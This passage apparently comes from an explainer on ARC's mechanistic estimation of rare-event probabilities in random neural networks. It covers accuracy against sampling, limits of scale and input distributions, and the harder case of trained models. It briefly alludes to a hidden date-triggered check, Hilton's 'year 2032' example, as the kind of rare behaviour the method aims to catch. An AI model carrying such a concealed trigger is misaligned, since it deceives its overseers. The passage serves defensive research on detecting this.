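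The advantage was largest for rare events. In one test, the task was to estimate the probability that a value computed by a four-layer network exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. It beat every baseline for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million. Sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695.

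Each of these networks has about 330,000 weights, while even a small deployed model like Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion. The most detailed version of the algorithm already did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The method also needs a mathematical formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the prompts that people write. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, despite doing fewer calculations.

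The biggest difference is that deployed models are trained. A random network has learned nothing, so it can't contain anything like Hilton's check for the year 2032. Training can also make particular high-order statistics important, and the algorithm would need to track the right ones. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step is to update the explanation as training changes the network, which ARC expects to be much harder.
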